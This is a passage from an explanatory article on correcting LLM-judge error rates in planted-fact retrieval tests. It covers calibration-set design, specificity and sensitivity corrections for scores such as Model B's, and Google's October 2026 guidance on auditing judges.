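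Planted-fact judges usually have a much higher J than the judges in this study, so such extreme reversals are less likely. But a judge can have a high J on one model's misses and a low one on another's, as with Models A and B. More labels don't fix this if they come from outputs unlike those being scored. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used error rates from a separate set of 288 labelled items to correct the difference between two experimental conditions. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger set would have narrowed it, but the result would still have depended on the assumption that the error rates from that set applied to both conditions.

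### Building the calibration set

In a planted-fact test, the tester can create answers that lack the fact instead of waiting for the model to fail. Each of these changes to the PistachioAI test keeps "a patent" as the reference answer, so the judge should reject the model's answer.

| Change to the haystack | Likely answer | Type of error it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the needle | "The text doesn't say." | Reporting that the fact is missing |
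| Change "a patent" to "a grant" | "A grant." | Giving a specific wrong answer |
| Change "a patent" to "some intellectual property" | "Some intellectual property." | Being too vague |
| Remove the needle and add a sentence about a rival's patent | "A patent." | Attributing the fact to the wrong company |

The answer in the last row, "A patent", matches the reference word for word, so a judge that sees only the question, the reference and the answer cannot detect that it came from the wrong sentence. This row belongs in the calibration set only if the answer names the rival.

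If the planted fact is well known, a model can state it from memory. A program should therefore search the outputs assumed to lack the fact for its key words and send any matches to a person.

Removing the needle is the easiest method, but used alone it overstates a judge's specificity, because almost any judge can reject "The text doesn't say." For Model B, with a judged score of 81% and a judge sensitivity of 99%, the corrected recall depends heavily on which negatives the tester used to measure specificity.

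| Negatives in the calibration set | Specificity | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only "The text doesn't say" | 100% | 82% |
| 70% "The text doesn't say", 20% specific errors, 10% vague answers | 91.5% | 80% |
| Only vague answers | 37% | 50% |

Model B's misses were all vague, so 50% is right for that model. For another model with the same judged score, 80% could be right. To find out, people have to read some of the tested model's real failures, including ones the judge accepted, and sort them by type. The tester can then combine the types in the same proportions. For LoCoMo, the wrong answers from the penfieldlabs audit are another source of vague negatives.

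Corrected scores can exceed 100% when the calibration set is harder than the answers under test. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' error rates on a full benchmark and used them to correct scores that were mostly for easier subsets. Thirty of the 35 corrected values were above 100%, and for 28 of those the entire interval was above 100%.

Answers that contain the fact need the same care. A tester can get them by putting the needle in a very short text, where the model will nearly always find it. But the model may then copy the needle's wording, which makes the answer easier to judge and the judge's sensitivity look higher. It is safer to use answers from the real test and have people confirm that the fact is there, without first seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its form and acknowledges that this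 pulls the labels towards the judge.

Lee and colleagues suggest that if a judge is less accurate on long answers than on short ones, researchers should measure its error rates separately for each group, correct each group's score, and then combine the corrected scores. The correction also works with more than two labels, but it needs more data because there are more error rates to estimate. A judge that can answer "yes", "partly" or "no" has six, compared with two for a yes-or-no judge.

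The number of labels needed depends on their purpose. The Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for checking that a judge agrees with people. That is enough to find an obvious fault in the prompt, but usually too few to correct a score. For example, a judge that rejects all 25 negatives in such a set could still have a true specificity as low as 86%.

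### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing judges. It starts with running the judge several times on the same output (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). Large swings in the score suggest that the marking criteria are ambiguous.

The next step is to measure the judge's agreement with human experts using a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa, because a lenient judge can appear accurate when most test items are valid.

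Google recommends using several judges. Each can mark a separate criterion, so good formatting doesn't influence the verdict on accuracy. Two or more different models can also mark the same output, and growing disagreement between them may mean the marking has become less reliable.

Judges can share errors, so *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. NUS AICET found that measuring each judge's error rates can work better than counting votes, using a correction that needed only five labelled datasets.

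Google's three checks can reveal a bad judge but don't correct the score. However, the comparison with experts already provides the labels needed to correct it.
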